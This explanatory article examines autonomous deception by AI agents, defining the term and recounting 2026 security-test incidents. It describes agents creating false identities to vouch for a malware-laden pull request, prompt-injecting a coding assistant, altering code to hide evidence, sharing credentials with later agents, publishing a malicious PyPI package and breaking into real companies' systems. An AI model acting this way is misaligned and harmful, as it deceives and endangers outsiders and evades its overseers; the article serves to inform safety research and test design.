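# Autonomous deception by AI agents: false identities, social engineering, supply-chain attacks and concealed evidence

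## What it means for an AI agent to deceive on its own initiative

In July 2026, during a security test at the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), an AI agent submitted malicious code to a real software project and then invented an independent reviewer to vouch for it. Nobody had instructed the agent to deceive, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). This is called autonomous deception, in which an AI agent causes false beliefs in people or systems to achieve a goal that a person gave it, though nobody instructed it to deceive.

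An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a code terminal or email. It issues a command, gets the result back as text, and uses that to choose its next command, often for hours, whereas a plain chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents. To be included, a product had to work with little oversight, break a broad objective such as "make money" into smaller steps, change things in the world through tools, and handle loosely specified tasks. In practice, it had to be able to make at least three tool calls without help and have permission to write to a computer.

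What an agent can do to other people depends on its access. An agent with an email account can write to strangers. An agent with an account on a code repository, a site where programmers store software and review each other's changes, can propose a change and argue with anyone who objects. If it can open new accounts, it can do all this under several names. It may also be able to edit the logs of its own activity if it has write access to the machine it runs on. These are ordinary permissions for an agent that does office or programming work. The people it deals with may not know it is an AI, since Staufer and colleagues found that most of the agents they studied do not disclose this by default.

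Words like "pursue" and "choose" are shorthand for computation when applied to AI agents, and "autonomous" means only that no person directed the step. None of these words implies free will or consciousness.

### With or without intent

Researchers disagree about whether deception requires intent. In *AI Deception: A Survey of Examples, Risks, and Potential Solutions* (2023), Park and colleagues defined it functionally, as systematically causing false beliefs in others to achieve some outcome other than the truth. They left out the system's own beliefs and goals because it is hard to say whether an AI system literally has any. They argued that what matters for managing risk is whether the system behaves in ways that we would call deceptive in a human.

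*AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls*, a later survey by Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), draws its definition of deception from the study of animal signals. A sender emits a signal, and a receiver forms a belief and acts on it. The signal is deceptive if the action benefits or could benefit the sender, the action is reasonable given the receiver's belief, and that belief differs from the sender's own. This definition doesn't require the sender to intend to deceive, but its last condition still relies to some extent on the sender having beliefs.

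Most philosophers hold that deception must be intentional. On the traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, to deceive is to intentionally cause a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. Someone who misremembers the date of a talk and tells a friend the wrong date has misled the friend but not deceived them, though a minority of philosophers would call that deception too.

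Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues formalised the stricter idea mathematically, and *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) restates their definition. Agent S deceives agent T about a proposition if S intentionally causes T's decision, T has a false belief about the proposition, and S does not believe it. Belief and intention are both inferred from behaviour. An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed the proposition to be true, and would have acted differently had it observed the opposite. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) puts the test of intention in practical terms. An agent intended an outcome if it would have chosen differently had that outcome been guaranteed anyway.

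A small war game illustrates the definition. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak, and only the signaller knows which. It chooses to defend or retreat. The opponent, which wants to attack only a weak signaller, sees this choice and then decides whether to attack. The signaller gets 2 points for avoiding attack and 1 for doing what suits its type, which is defending if strong and retreating if weak. If a weak signaller retreats, the opponent can tell it is weak and attacks, so the signaller scores 1. If it defends, the opponent treats it as strong and does not attack, so it scores 2. It therefore bluffs by defending. If the opponent were instead fixed never to attack, the weak signaller would retreat and score 3. Its only reason to defend was to prevent the attack, so it prevented the attack intentionally. The bluff meets all the conditions of the definition, because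 the opponent also acts as if the signaller were strong, which the signaller does not believe.

Whether a simulated robot hand described by Park and colleagues was deceptive depends on the definition. OpenAI researchers trained the hand to grasp a ball by rewarding it whenever a human reviewer, watching from one camera angle, approved. The hand learned to sit between the camera and the ball so that it appeared to be grasping the ball, and reviewers approved although it had never touched it. This is deception on the functional definition, because training reinforced a behaviour that won approval by creating a false belief. It is not deception on the traditional definition, because the system had no explicit awareness of the reviewer or the reviewer's beliefs. The behavioural definition seems to give no clear answer, because it depends on whether "the agent" is the finished controller or the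 training process. The finished controller would keep putting the hand in the same place whatever the reviewers did, but the training process would not have favoured that position if reviewers had approved every attempt.

The stricter definitions are even harder to apply to language models. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that what a model appears to believe changes easily with context, and that models readily take the description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. It is also easy to see deceit where there is none. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, imagines a machine that tosses one coin to decide whether it will trade on insider information and another to decide whether it will admit this. A quarter of the time it announces that it will trade and will not admit it, which looks like deceit even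 though nothing in the machine selected the concealment for its effect on anyone. A better test is to compare different falsehoods. If a model tends to deny trades that it made, but does not tend to confess to trades that it never made, it probably lies partly because the lie is useful. Shkolnikov regards Park and colleagues' definition as useful for classifying risks but too coarse for explaining mechanisms, which seems right.

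The functional definition is easier to apply to incidents, because investigators can establish what an agent sent, who received it and how the message could have helped the agent's task. But functional definitions depend on a regular pattern of behavior, and an incident may be a single episode. In such cases investigators rely on recorded reasoning, the text a model writes while working out what to do. This text is useful evidence of an agent's aims, but it can be incomplete or unfaithful, and Chen, Fang and colleagues note that nobody knows whether it amounts to genuine intention.

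People can deceive without saying anything false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's examples include wearing a police uniform, staying silent, and saying something true that implies something false. An agent could deceive by altering a log. Strictly speaking, deceiving someone means succeeding in misleading them, so a trick that fools nobody is only an attempt. The invented reviewer of July 2026 did not persuade the project's maintainer. That failure matters less for judging risk than it may seem to, because the maintainer's caution, rather than any restraint by the agent, stopped the code.

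### Error, orders and hijacking

Suppose a user asks an agent to get a refund for a working toaster that the user doesn't want. The agent emails the shop to say that the toaster arrived broken. Whether this is autonomous deception depends on how the agent came to make that claim.

An AI agent deceives on its own initiative if, for example, the user asks only for a refund, and the agent reads the returns policy, finds that the deadline has passed for unwanted goods but not for faulty ones, and makes up a fault.

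If the agent had confused the toaster with a kettle that really did arrive broken, its claim would have been an honest error. The shop would be just as misled, but the agent would not have made the false claim because it was useful. Chen, Fang and colleagues make the same distinction for invented references. A model that invents a citation because it has no access to the real one is making an error, even if the citation pleases the user. The false citation counts as deception if it becomes more likely when it is more useful, recurs in similar situations, and influences the person who receives it. It would therefore help to know whether the agent also reports nonexistent faults when no refund depends on them.

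In a middle case, the agent never checked the toaster and claimed it was faulty because refunds require a fault. The traditional definition does not count this as deception, since the agent did not believe that the toaster worked. An amended version by the philosopher Thomas Carson, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, does count it, because it requires only that the deceiver not believe the claim to be true. Carson's version fits language models better because they often make unsupported claims instead of saying that they don't know.

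Now suppose the user told the agent to write that the toaster was broken. The user is then the deceiver, using the agent as an instrument. Shah, Irpan and colleagues of Google DeepMind call this misuse in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). They distinguish it from mistakes, where the system does not know that it is causing harm, and from misalignment, where it knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent. They draw the distinction because restricting who may use a system helps against malicious users but doesn't stop the system from misbehaving when its users mean well. They add that the areas overlap. A user who says "get the money back, whatever it takes" has not ordered a lie but has made one more likely.

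The last possibility is that an outsider gave the agent its instructions. While looking up the shop's policy, the agent opens a web page on which a fraudster has hidden a message telling AI systems to report the goods as broken and have the refund paid into the fraudster's account. This is prompt injection, which means placing text where an AI system will read it in order to make the system follow the writer's instructions. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) calls such attacks agent hijacking. CAISI's *Technical Blog* explains that they work because agents generally receive their trusted instructions and the outside material they work on as a single input. In CAISI's tests of a model from October 2024, new attacks designed for that model raised the success rate from 11% to 81%. One task that CAISI planted was to send a personalised phishing email to everyone the agent's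 user was due to meet. A hijacked agent can therefore carry out an elaborate deception that it did not devise, so investigators have to check what an agent had read before they conclude that the deception was its own idea.

### The working categories

Seven categories cover most of what agents have done in the public cases.

| Category | Definition | Illustration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False identity | An account or persona through which an agent passes as a person, or as several independent people | A second account praises what the first one wrote |
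| Social engineering | Manipulating a person into granting access, approval or information | An agent poses as a locked-out employee to get a password reset |
| Supply-chain attack | Reaching a target by corrupting software that the target, or others, will install and trust | An agent slips harmful code into a free component that many programs use |
| Evidence concealment | Hiding, altering or inventing records so that others cannot see what the agent did | An agent deletes the log entries for its own commands |
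| Misreporting | A false or incomplete account by an agent of its own work, given to the people it works for | An agent reports that all tests passed, having skipped half of them |
| Coercion | Pressing a person by threat, such as blackmail | An agent threatens to reveal a manager's secret unless the manager cancels its shutdown |
| Coordination between agents | Agents helping one another towards a goal, through messages, accounts or files, without a person having arranged it | One agent leaves login details where the next will find them |

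An early case combines false identity with social engineering. The Alignment Research Center tested GPT-4 by giving it the task of hiring a person online to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep bots out. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment. Park and colleagues stress that nobody had suggested lying, though they also report that a human evaluator gave the model several hints when it got stuck. An agent that only fails to mention being an AI is a weaker case, and the term "false identity" is best reserved for accounts and personas presented as human.

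Misreporting and evidence concealment can look alike. Misreporting concerns what an agent tells the people it works for. In an experiment that Shkolnikov discusses, GPT-4 played an investment manager, traded on an insider tip and then avoided disclosing this to its fictional boss. If it had also altered the trading records, that would have been evidence concealment.

The list includes coercion and coordination because they turn up in the same incidents as the other items and because a check for false statements alone would miss them. Neither has to involve a falsehood, since a blackmailer may threaten to reveal something true and two agents can share a file openly.

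### Capture-the-flag tests and cyber classifiers

Several of the 2026 cases began in capture-the-flag tests, security exercises in which an agent must break into a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. AISI runs these tests on cyber ranges, networks that mimic real systems, and leaves the agent to work through many steps on its own. An agent that attacks the practice network is doing as it was told, but its permission does not extend beyond the exercise. If it also has access to the open internet, as AISI's agents did, it can use the same methods on people who never agreed to take part.

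The testers had also switched off the cyber classifiers, the filters that a developer runs alongside a model to block dangerous security-related activity. Anthropic says the classifiers on its Claude Fable 5 model are meant to block all prohibited uses, which include writing malware, compromising a software supply chain and tampering with logs. They are also meant to block dangerous work that security professionals do routinely, such as penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system), until the company can better limit access to people it trusts. Ordinary debugging and defensive work should pass, but the filters stop some of it because Anthropic set them to err on the side of blocking. When the classifiers detect cyber use, Fable 5 falls back to a weaker model, Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic's system card, the technical report that accompanies a release.

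These filters clearly cover supply-chain attacks, log tampering and phishing that delivers malware. Social engineering without malware or some other cyber element is outside their scope, although separate classifiers may handle some of it. An agent that invents a persona just to win an argument would probably not trigger a cyber classifier. A classifier also doesn't change what the underlying model is inclined to do, which is part of why testers turn it off when they want to see the model's full abilities.

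AISI says that the configurations it tested are not commercially available, but some users outside the testing institutes do get models with fewer restrictions. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported in June that Anthropic would lift some safeguards on Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers. That model was behind most of the actions that AISI later recorded.

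## False identities and a malicious code change: the British test of July 2026

Between 25 and 28 July 2026, AI agents taking part in an AISI security test tried to deceive software developers outside the test. AISI disclosed this on 4 August in a public summary and a 35-page technical report, which left out the names of the people involved. About two weeks later, Reuters identified one of them, a student in Texas, and published his account. AISI and Anthropic published separate analyses on 23 October.

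### The test

AISI tested seven models in 122 runs across two practice networks, to compare a new network with one it already used. Each agent ran inside a sandbox, a virtual machine isolated from AISI's other systems. No agent tried to break out of its sandbox.

AISI deliberately gave the sandboxed agents internet access so that they could download tools and so that the test would resemble the conditions in which a skilled human attacker works. It also switched off the cyber classifiers. AISI did not instruct the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had not been sure that models with alignment training (training meant to make a model behave as its developers intend) needed to be told.

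Willison (2026), a software developer who reproduced parts of the technical report on his blog, was not at all surprised that agents attacked real targets in this set-up. The attacks did surprise AISI, which had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and admitted that it had been too slow to revisit that judgment.

AISI found unsanctioned actions, meaning actions outside the scope of the test, in 10 of the 122 runs.

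| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

AISI did not name the other five models (iTnews, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, 2026), so outsiders can't tell whether those models stayed within bounds because of their training or because they were less capable.

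Most of the 19 actions belonged to a few connected efforts. Seven came from a single Mythos 5 run, according to *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), a post on the security writer Bruce Schneier's blog that summarizes the technical report. One of those seven was looking up public information about a project's developers, which deceives nobody, and another was a whole supply-chain attack with several stages. The total is therefore not a count of deceptive acts, and it depends a good deal on how the investigators divided up what they saw.

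### The wrong target

The agent in that run first attacked the practice network, as instructed. It looked outside the network only after those attempts had failed, according to Constantin (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*. The agent noticed that a machine in the network was contacting GitHub, a widely used code repository site, and searched GitHub for a project from which that machine might be downloading software. The agent could get its own code onto the machine by corrupting such a project.

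The agent settled on myNetwork, a free network-scanning program that it had found by searching for words related to the exercise. It had also found an apparent link between the project and the practice network, as SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) explains. The project's maintainer, the developer who decides which changes go into the program, had an email address at an internet domain that also appeared in the practice network's record of recent address lookups.

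Neither match was good evidence. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, AISI's follow-up study, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) point out that a project found by searching for the exercise's theme is bound to fit it. The lookups were for widely used services, and the program had no connection with the test.

Picking the wrong project was a mistake and did not by itself deceive anyone. If the maintainer had accepted the agent's malicious code, the agent would have been no closer to the flag, but the code would have reached whoever installed the real program next. That might not have been many people. When AISI's researchers later questioned Mythos 5 about the target, it described a tiny hobby project whose releases had been downloaded two or three times each. Reuters compared the method to the SolarWinds and NotPetya attacks, which spread through software that large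 organisations relied on. The comparison is fair for supply-chain attacks in general but overstates the harm this one could have done.

### The code change and the efforts to get it accepted

The agent opened an account under a false identity, miraholt31, and used it to submit a pull request (a proposed change to a project's code) that looked like an ordinary bug fix. According to iTnews, the change contained a hidden malware dropper, a small program that installs other harmful software. The pull request was an attempted supply-chain attack, but it could not affect the program unless a maintainer merged it, or accepted it into the code.

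While it waited for an answer, the agent used more false identities to email two developers and followed the emails with five file transfers, according to the technical report's timeline as Willison reproduces it. In some of the messages, it tried to persuade the recipients to accept the change. Others carried malicious downloads, which SC Media reports were meant to infect the developers' computers and capture their GitHub login details so that the agent could merge the change itself. AISI said it had never before seen an agent aim social engineering at real people.

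The agent also targeted the maintainer's coding assistant, Claude Code, which, like the agent itself, was made by Anthropic. It posted a bug report on myPhotos, the maintainer's second project, containing hidden instructions meant to make Claude Code run harmful code while investigating the supposed bug. This kind of attack is called prompt injection. The agent also left a message for the next AI agent that came by, falsely stating that the code change already had approval. The message was made to look as though an automated bot had written it.

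Those two posts belong with the supply-chain attack, since their purpose was to get bad code into a trusted project through a trusted assistant. They don't fit neatly under false identity or social engineering, which both concern people. They were still deceptive. The message about the approval was written to make its reader treat a false statement as true, and it could have worked without any person seeing it.

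In one of these efforts, a suspicious outsider tested the code from the bug report in their own sandbox, and the agent briefly had access to that sandbox. AISI said that some of the agents' actions had "a limited real-world effect, but in contained circumstances", and this seems to be an example.

### The argument with the student

Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old computer science student at the University of Texas at Dallas, had been turned down for more than 20 summer internships. He was looking for small projects on GitHub that needed help, because some employers treat a programmer's activity there as evidence of ability. Reuters interviewed him and checked his story against archived GitHub messages and emails from the time (Carrier Management, 2026).

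Demir noticed the pull request on myNetwork and correctly warned in a public post that it contained a hidden malware dropper. SC Media reports that he later found the bug report on myPhotos and also ran the suspicious code in a sandbox, so he was probably the outsider whose sandbox the agent briefly entered.

Posting as miraholt31, the agent first denied that the change downloaded or executed anything. iTnews reports that it then replaced the harmful code with a new version while publicly claiming to have fixed an accidental mistake. According to SC Media, it said the original code was left over from private testing and kept urging the maintainer to merge the change. The agent contradicted its initial denial by acknowledging that the code had been there.

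The replacement was evidence concealment because the agent altered the record others were examining, so that anyone who joined the discussion late would find something different from what Demir had found. The denials were lies, but they don't count as misreporting because the agent told them to outsiders.

A second account then joined the discussion under the name "Lena Brandt", supposedly an engineer in Germany who used myNetwork. Brandt claimed to have personally reviewed the code and found nothing wrong with it. The miraholt31 account thanked Brandt for the independent verification. The same agent wrote both sides of this exchange to make the maintainer think that two people who had looked at the code disagreed with Demir. The exchange therefore involved both a false identity and social engineering.

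AISI published a summary of the agent's recorded reasoning from just before Brandt's comment. The agent planned to post the comment a few minutes after its own rebuttal "so it reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated". This is the clearest evidence of intent in the case, because the delay did not improve the code or make the comment more accurate, and could only affect who readers thought had written it. The quoted words come from the summary and may not be exactly what the model wrote, but the comment did appear and the first account did treat it as independent.

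The tactic nearly worked on Demir. He told Reuters that the replies "made me second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone". He had good reason to hesitate, since two apparently knowledgeable people had explained in detail why he was mistaken, and a false accusation would have been embarrassing for someone trying to impress employers. He checked his finding again with the help of Anthropic's Claude chatbot, unaware that he was arguing with another of the company's models, and decided he had been right.

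The maintainer agreed with him and rejected the change "for security reasons". According to AISI, the agent considered trying again under a new identity. GitHub later suspended the fake personas under its rules on deceptive behaviour and hacking.

The agent failed to get its code accepted, but it did deceive Demir, who learned that it was an AI only when AISI contacted him. He told Reuters, "I actually thought it was a human because it was clearly lying to me." Many people probably also treat lying as a sign that they are dealing with a human, but that assumption is no longer safe.

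Human attackers have used similar methods. Piergiorgio Ladisa, a researcher in software supply-chain security, told Reuters of at least one earlier attempt to trick a maintainer into accepting malicious code. Ladisa was concerned about scale. Inventing several people and keeping their stories consistent takes a human attacker time, but an agent can do it within a single task, and many agents can run at once. Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London emphasised the exchange with Demir, which he said "crossed the line from autonomous hacking to interactive deception".

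### What the agent recorded about its surroundings

The agent considered whether it was dealing with the real world. In a passage of the technical report quoted by iTnews, it wrote that it seemed more likely that "GitHub is genuinely real". Yet it appears to have concluded that the developers were characters in the exercise. SC Media reports that the agent's reasoning was inconsistent, treating its surroundings as real in some passages and as part of the test in others.

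AISI said it could not be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real, and researchers disagree about how much this matters to whether its conduct counts as deception. Its statements were false either way, and it wrote Brandt's comment to make the reader, whoever it thought that was, believe that Brandt was someone else.

### The other runs

Another Mythos 5 agent posted its GitHub login details in a public place where other agents working on the same challenge might find them, according to iTnews, and later added instructions on how they should work together. The agents were working at the same time or one after another, and had no sanctioned way to communicate. Agents in later runs found and used the login details and instructions. SC Media describes one GitHub repository that served as a message board.

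This was coordination between agents, and unlike the attack on myNetwork, it succeeded. Anyone could have read the messages. The coordination matters for deception because it lets every later agent use a false identity that one agent has built up, with an account and some history of activity, even after the agent that created it is stopped.

GitHub noticed some of the activity on its own. SC Media reports that GitHub suspended one agent's account after the agent had created several malicious repositories, and that the agent appealed the suspension.

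The two actions by GPT-5.6 Sol were of a different kind. In a single run, the agent got past checks meant to keep bots out and opened accounts with six providers of domain-name (DNS) and tunnelling services, which can make a program on a private machine reachable from the public internet. It used the accounts to expose an attack tool to the internet. The tool was aimed at a machine inside the practice network, which the agent had permission to attack, but it failed for a technical reason. In four runs, Mythos 5 also exposed attack tools to the internet in a similar way.

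ABC News' *AI models used fake identities to trick humans in cyberattack* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had tried to trick humans. The more detailed iTnews account doesn't support that. It describes an agent that passed itself off as a person to automated sign-up systems, a mild form of false identity, and mentions no attempt to persuade anyone. Mythos 5 carried out the sustained deception of particular people in this incident.

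### How AISI found out

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team received an alert that data was leaving one of the test systems through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The staff running the test began examining the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the pull request. Within about an hour of the alert, they had declared a security incident, ended every run and isolated the machines. AISI also suspended its staff's access to four models, including Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

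The response was fast, but the alert came about three days after the first unsanctioned actions. General monitoring of AISI's network produced it, because nobody had set up real-time monitoring of the agents' actions. The alert also depended on the agent's use of Tor. If the agent had sent the same emails and comments over an ordinary connection, the security team might have taken much longer to notice.

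Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, "You just don't test without monitoring." Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, called the experiment "good science and reasonable practice". He thought AISI was right to disclose what had happened, but agreed that purpose-built monitoring should have been running from the start.

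Demir and the maintainer, who stopped the code, were not responsible for the agent. Demir happened to be looking for projects to work on and to look closely at this one, and the maintainer took a stranger's warning seriously. AISI acknowledged that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance, and that no technical barrier would reliably stop a more capable agent.

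After containing the incident, AISI searched all 122 runs with automated tools and had experts read the results. It then turned to its older tests, and by early August it had scanned about 40,000 transcripts, containing nearly four million messages, for similar behaviour it might have missed. It also worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and to notify the users they had contacted.

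AISI seems unlikely to have disclosed the incident for publicity. It doesn't sell AI models, and the disclosure was embarrassing to it. GitHub also confirmed that the agents had broken its terms of service, and Reuters confirmed the central exchange from records that AISI did not control. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, some commentators had wondered whether Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking publicity when they disclosed incidents of their own a few days earlier.

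### How far the findings extend

AISI asked readers to interpret the incident cautiously because it had observed a small number of events under very specific conditions. It had created some of those conditions itself, for instance by giving some agents a faulty prompt that made the task look impossible without breaking the rules. It found no evidence of real-world harm and no clear sign of similar activity outside tests. It could not say how likely such behaviour would be elsewhere.

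Järviniemi and colleagues later tested whether the attack was a one-off. They wrote 100 scenarios in which a model faces a security challenge, learns that earlier attempts have failed, and could get further by attacking an outsider's software. Another AI model simulated everything the tested model encountered, including the websites and people, so nobody real was at risk. The researchers recorded how far each model went, from investigating an outsider, to creating a fake identity, to influencing a human reviewer, to trying to deliver malicious code.

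| Model | Simulated runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason recorded for holding back |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
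| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Mythos 5 was the worst by a wide margin, but the problem was not confined to that model or to one company. A month earlier, in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), AISI had already warned that OpenAI's newer model carried out such attacks more often than its predecessors. Models' reasons for holding back matter as much as the rates. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, but in its recorded reasoning it mostly cited practical difficulties, which a more capable model with the same attitude might overcome. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because in 153 of its 200 runs it ran out of room to process more text before the scenario ended.

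These percentages don't estimate how often the models would attack anyone in practice, because every scenario begins after the permitted routes have failed, when the incentive to attack is greatest. Some models also produced text questioning whether the situation was real. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, so it might act differently on the real internet, although attacking an outsider would have broken its instructions whether or not the results were real.

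Constantin reports that Anthropic's own replays of the incident also gave low figures for its newer models. Järviniemi and colleagues are not convinced that the low figures reflect better character. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in a test of its alignment in only 2% of runs, while the newer models suspected this much more often. The newer models may have behaved well because they thought someone was checking, and the data can't separate that explanation from a real improvement.

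Anthropic called the episode "a serious failure of alignment", but both published analyses come from organisations with a stake in the outcome, since Anthropic built the model and AISI ran the test. In August, AISI said it intended to have METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, conduct a review. By late October, AISI was sharing the transcripts with METR for the review.

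### What AISI changed

AISI's most important change was to stop allowing full internet access by default in tests like this one. Staff now have to justify it each time. AISI is also building network controls into its practice networks so that agents can reach only the services they need. All its other evaluations already had such controls. By October, open internet access was no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

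It is also introducing live monitoring that can flag or block actions outside a test's permitted scope. SC Media reports that this will include language models that check agents' actions. In July, such a monitor could have intervened when the agent opened its first false account, well before Demir saw anything.

AISI is also adding checks that every task has correct instructions and that an agent can solve it by the intended route. It suggested that prompts should define more clearly what an agent may do and explicitly discourage deceiving real people. Such prompts are easy to write and may help, but they rely on the agent to comply. AISI concluded more broadly that containment should not depend on a model complying with its limits. AISI (2026) repeated in October that a test environment has to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

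## A malicious package in a public software registry: the Anthropic incidents

On 30 July 2026, five days before AISI disclosed its incident, Anthropic reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during security tests. Anthropic had told its agents that they had no internet access, whereas AISI had deliberately given its agents access. In the case that later worried Anthropic most, Mythos 5 published a malicious package to a public software registry, where anyone could install it.

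Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company found the incidents. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Two days later, Anthropic started checking its own tests for anything similar and stopped all its cyber evaluations. It reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents across six runs, the earliest of which dated from April. It managed to reach two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

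All six runs were capture-the-flag tests in an environment run by Irregular, an outside company that helps Anthropic evaluate its models. Anthropic told the models in the prompt that the environment was a simulation with no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, some of the machines did have access, and neither company knew. The prompt set no limits on where the models could look for the flag. As in AISI's test, the cyber classifiers were off.

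### How one package reaches strangers

A package is a bundle of ready-made code that programmers install instead of writing everything themselves. A public registry stores packages for anyone to download. Most Python software comes from one such registry, the Python Package Index (PyPI). Anyone can publish there, and users create about 700 to 800 new projects a day. Installing a package can run code it contains, so a malicious package may do damage before anybody has looked at it. Many packages also rely on others, which the installer fetches automatically, so people often run code by authors they have never heard of.

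Harm from a malicious package can spread quickly. PyPI's report on the LiteLLM and Telnyx attacks (2026) describes an unrelated case from a few months earlier, in which attackers put credential-stealing code into new versions of LiteLLM, a package with 15 to 20 million installs a week. PyPI quarantined the bad versions after about two and a half hours, but by then they had been downloaded more than 119,000 times. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installs fetch whatever version is latest. Stolen credentials may let attackers publish under other developers' names, so one bad package can lead to more. PyPI advises developers to specify exact package versions and to wait a few days before accepting new releases, which gives researchers time to find malware.

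A malicious package is usually less dangerous under a new name, because no existing software depends on it. Its author has to persuade people to install it or hope they do so by mistake. The package Mythos 5 published had a new name, which is one reason it reached so few systems.

### The package incident

Mythos 5's task was to break into a fictional company. In the company's files, it found setup instructions telling new developers to install a package that did not exist on PyPI. The agent expected that if it published a package under that name, the company's systems would install it and run its code. Anthropic doesn't know whether the exercise's designers intended this solution but considers it plausible. Publishing the package would have harmed nobody in a properly sealed simulation.

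Anthropic's longer analysis, published in September, shows how persistent the agent was. It settled on the plan around the 67th of its 1,881 actions but did not publish the package until about the 1,400th. In between, it mostly tried to get a PyPI account. To pay for a phone number, it looked for cryptocurrency and tried to use payment credentials. Those efforts failed, but it eventually got an account another way. Anthropic said that a human participant would probably have realised by then that this was no longer just an exercise.

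The package then ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies, which install new packages in isolated environments to check them for malware. One company's scanner leaked its credentials to the agent, which used them to get into the company's live database. When the agent published the package, it had not known this company existed. The agent was preparing another malicious package when the session timed out.

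Anthropic first said the package was online for roughly an hour before it was removed, later about 90 minutes, and finally less than an hour. In *Edition 14*, a journalist's newsletter, Hakan (2026) followed a tip to a package called mlflow-ui in PyPI's public records. According to those records, PyPI quarantined the package within 18 minutes of its publication on 18 July, and the standard Python installer downloaded it 19 times that day. The 19 downloads are consistent with Anthropic's count of 15 systems if some systems downloaded the package more than once.

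Anthropic says PyPI's security systems removed the package automatically. *KI außer Kontrolle* (2026), a report in the Austrian newspaper Heute, instead credits a security expert in Vienna with discovering the malware and warning about it. Both accounts may be right, because reports from trusted researchers can trigger PyPI's automatic quarantine.

Hakan points out that the genuine package with a similar name, mlflow, had 778,243 downloads on the same day. If 1% of those downloads had been of the malicious package instead, it could have stolen almost 7,800 sets of credentials. This figure is only an illustration, and 1% seems far too high for a package that nobody was advertising. Still, the name created a real risk that a stranger would install the package by mistake, even though the agent had taken the name from the fictional company's instructions.

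### Deception without a conversation

The agent in AISI's test had to argue with a student and a maintainer, who stopped it. Mythos 5 instead gave a credential-stealing program the name of an ordinary developer tool and waited for machines to install it, without having to persuade anyone. Nobody had a chance to object before the code ran, so protection depended on how quickly the registry reacted and how well the installing systems isolated new software. Mythos 5 also had no control over who its victims would be.

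It's less clear whether the package deceived anyone. The agent meant to fool the fictional company's systems, which never installed it. Security scanners did install it, but they exist to examine software that might be malicious. Anthropic believes that the scanner that leaked its credentials in the real attack treated PyPI packages as safe to install. This is the closest the case came to a successful deception.

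Anthropic found no sign that any of the agents tried to hide evidence or coordinate with other agents. Checking only for lies to people, false records or secret messages would have revealed little, even though an agent had gained access to a real company's database.

### How the models responded to signs that their targets were real

Soon after choosing its plan, Mythos 5 noticed that PyPI's protection against bots looked real, and it considered that it might be on the real internet. It wrote that publishing the package there would be an attack and "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then convinced itself that the environment was staged. It did not recognise the organisations vouching for the security of its connections, although they were genuine, and it took the date on the systems, which was in 2026, as proof of staging. When security scanners began installing the package,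 it assumed that they were scripted characters in the exercise.

Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company when it came across a real one with almost the same name. In all four runs, it recognised that the company's system was real but never stopped for that reason. In two of them, it decided that the real company must be part of the exercise. It obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. Anthropic described this in July as the most serious impact of the three incidents. In the most aggressive run, the model also deleted a user's account.

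The third model was an internal research model that Anthropic did not intend to release. When its target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours, the model searched for it. It concluded that it was inside a sealed copy of the internet, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into a company's system. Eventually it recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and ended the attack.

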